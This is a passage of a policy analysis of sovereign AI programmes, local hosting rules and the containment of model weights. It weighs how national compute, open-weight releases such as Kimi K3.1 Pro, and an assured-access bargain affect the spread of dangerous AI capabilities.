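Governments can also respond to dependence by developing their own models. Training engineers and building chip clusters could eventually produce developers capable of making dangerous models. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) compares programmes under way by November 2024. Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and France took rather different approaches.

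| Country | Chips | Model | How developers made it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon | SEA-LION, for 11 South-East Asian languages | The first version from scratch; later ones from Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | About 256 Nvidia H100s, through Amazon, for the newest model | Falcon | From scratch |
| France | 1,456 H100s added to the state-owned Jean Zay supercomputer | Bloom, a multilingual model that predates the upgrade | From scratch, by the American company Hugging Face and others |

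None of the three was close to the frontier. Singapore's first models had at most 7 billion weights and were trained on 980 billion tokens. Chavez puts OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion weights and 13 trillion training tokens, or roughly 250 times as many weights and 13 times as many tokens. Singapore's SEA-LION still beat GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in South-East Asian languages, the sort of task the country wanted it for.

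Reaching the Diffusion Rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes 25,000 H100s about four months. France's 1,456 new chips would take nearly six years, and the UAE's 256 would take more than 32 years, even if they were used for nothing else. The newest leading models have probably used more than 10²⁶ operations.

These figures are two years old, and the UAE may now be an exception. If G42 bought all 35,000 Blackwell chips that Washington has allowed it, and each did about twice the work of an H100, the chips could complete 10²⁶ operations in around six weeks. That is enough computing power for a serious developer, although G42 would have to take the chips away from paying customers.

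Other countries have much less computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. That leaves roughly 18% for all other countries, and American companies run a good part of it. Chatham House compares the EU's €20 billion plan for AI computing centres with the $500 billion planned for Stargate, a single American project.

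According to a memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, many projects also lack clear funding and technical skills, which leaves a significant gap between what governments announce and what they can operate. The memo doesn't count how many projects work, so it supports general caution about announcements but not an estimate of the failure rate. It also suggests that governments often haven't decided which tasks need the best AI and which could use something "good enough".

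A hosting rule by itself adds even less expertise than a national programme. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records which of them each country's companies are linked to and which take place on its soil. Vietnam hosts four of the recorded activities, including chip assembly and testing, but its own companies are linked to only one. Switzerland's companies are linked to nine, though only one takes place in Switzerland. A foreign company can similarly run a model in a country for years without teaching anyone there how to train one.

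Good researchers trained by a national programme may leave to work for the companies that already lead. Britain's universities and investors helped to create the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, and Chatham House describes a steady flow of British researchers to the United States afterwards.

Some companies other than the leading American developers want to build dangerous capabilities for defensive work or sale. During the June suspension, Sakana AI in Tokyo and 360 Security in Beijing launched models as alternatives to Mythos and Fable (Constantin, 2026, *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on*). The suspension was only two weeks old, so both companies must have started work before it, though it gave them a good opportunity to find customers. So far, most national programmes have mainly adapted existing models or built small ones,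 and few have added a developer that could make the most dangerous models.

### Would secure access calm a race?

*The Dangers of AI Sovereignty* (Frazier, 2025), an article in the American legal publication Lawfare, argues that even unsuccessful national programmes could make the world more dangerous if they pushed governments into a race. The argument is about what the article calls strong sovereignty, in which a country gets its data, chips, skilled people and energy only from domestic sources. Under weak sovereignty, trusted allies may control some of these inputs.

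Frazier expects strong sovereignty to concentrate AI development in a few institutions close to the state. Governments that treat AI as a national security matter will want to approve who works on it, and only state-backed companies or firms with military ties may be able to afford the chips. Military projects then draw money and attention away from medicine and climate research. As other governments see this and do the same, cooperation declines and countries enter the rivalry they were trying to protect themselves against.

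Sovereignty policies could plausibly speed the development of dangerous AI, and rivalry between the United States and China already shows some of this effect. But most of the evidence in Frazier's article is political speeches, companies' requests to the US government and France's promotion of its developer Mistral. None of that shows the policies have actually made anyone develop dangerous AI faster. Frazier also warned that open-source AI might falter as governments favoured secret projects. In the 20 months since, Chinese open models have become far more popular, although Meta, once the leading American supporter of open models, has reduced its support.

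A hosting rule also usually requires much less than strong sovereignty. The hospital in A can comply while using a foreign model on foreign chips, as long as both are in the country. Supporters of hosting rules can reply that secure access at home would reduce the motive to race, because a government that knows its hospitals and army will keep their access to AI has less need to build its own.

A memo from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance gives this reply some support. It finds that most middle powers and poorer countries want sovereignty because they fear dependence and exploitation, and that catastrophic risks from AI have hardly featured in their debates. European politicians' reaction to the June suspension fits this account. The memo also discusses an "assured access" bargain, in which the United States would guarantee a country access to its best models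 in exchange for safety and security commitments.

The bargain would be hard to make. The memo reports that many governments don't regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner, and that safety commitments about remote catastrophes have little appeal where jobs and development are more urgent. According to the memo, the bargain is most workable with countries that have something the United States wants, such as India's data or Brazil's energy. Even those countries may be able to use their leverage only once, because companies would then look for other suppliers.

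Local hosting could make an American promise more believable and give A less reason to build a rival model. It would do so only if A held a working key, which B would be reluctant to allow.

The reply is more convincing than the arms race argument when applied to countries like A, which mostly want a dependable service and couldn't reach the frontier soon anyway. It has little bearing on the United States and China, which are competing with each other for military and economic reasons. Neither will slow down just because another country, such as Singapore, has secure access to AI for its hospitals.

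### When keeping weights at home works

A state might instead use location to contain a dangerous model. If B keeps the training and all copies of the weights in a few well-guarded buildings on its own soil, nobody can steal the weights from a less secure site abroad. This is an argument for an outward rule in B and against the inward rule that A wants.

Containment works only as long as the weights stay secret and nobody else can build a comparable model. Rivals may distil the contained model if B sells access to it. They may also reach the same ability independently, and in cybersecurity the best open developers have recently needed about half a year to do so. Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that a June warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand amounts to an admission that governments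 can no longer limit AI's offensive hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

That goes a little too far, because a six-month delay is valuable. Security teams with early access to a restricted model can find and fix flaws before attackers have a model as good. They also need to get the fixes installed, because the Firefox test shows that an attacker with an open model can learn about a flaw from its patch. B's best use of containment is therefore to give defenders a head start, which does less good if A's hospital can't use the restricted model or apply its fixes.

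Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no hosting rule can bring all the copies back within a country's borders. Until 4 November 2026, Moonshot could have kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in China by guarding its own servers. It published them that day, and within hours anyone in any country could have had a copy.

A developer can still limit some dangerous abilities before it releases a model's weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working attack code and deliberately reduced it. When Moonshot announced this in October, outsiders couldn't check its figures because it hadn't yet released the weights. Someone with the weights, enough chips and suitable examples may also be able to train the ability back in. The reduction should still stop less skilled attackers and, unlike a hosting rule, it works wherever the model runs.

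Governments that develop their own models have mostly released the weights. Chavez lists seven national model projects, all of which had released their weights or intended to. Releasing weights helps a small country spread its language, attract researchers and gain a say in international rules, and it gives local companies a substitute if a foreign supplier cuts them off. It does little harm while the models are weak. A country that kept this policy after reaching the frontier would spread dangerous capabilities far more widely than one that never built a model.

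### Which effect is largest today

Substitution is currently the largest of these effects, because many buyers already use open models and those models are only months behind. Hosting rules account for a small part of it. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek would probably keep publishing capable models without the rules, since low prices and fears of an American cut-off also bring them users. On balance, the rules probably speed up proliferation slightly by adding to demand for open models.

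Stricter rules would have a larger effect. The EU's fourth level would probably exclude American closed models. If the EU put most public bodies at that level, thousands of hospitals and ministries would need an alternative, and open models would be the obvious one. A longer American suspension, or one that covered every leading developer, could have the same result without any change in European law.

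The effect would shrink if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Hürriyet Daily News that China wouldn't want models as capable as Mythos to be open if it considered them risky. Developers could also stop because training is getting more expensive while anyone can use the resulting models for free. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability.

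If the best open models fell two years behind closed ones, containing a closed model would delay the spread of its capabilities by two years instead of six months, and a stolen copy would give the thief a much longer advantage. The security of each local site would then matter far more for proliferation. Governments would also have a stronger reason to develop their own models, because free open models would no longer be good enough for their most demanding work.
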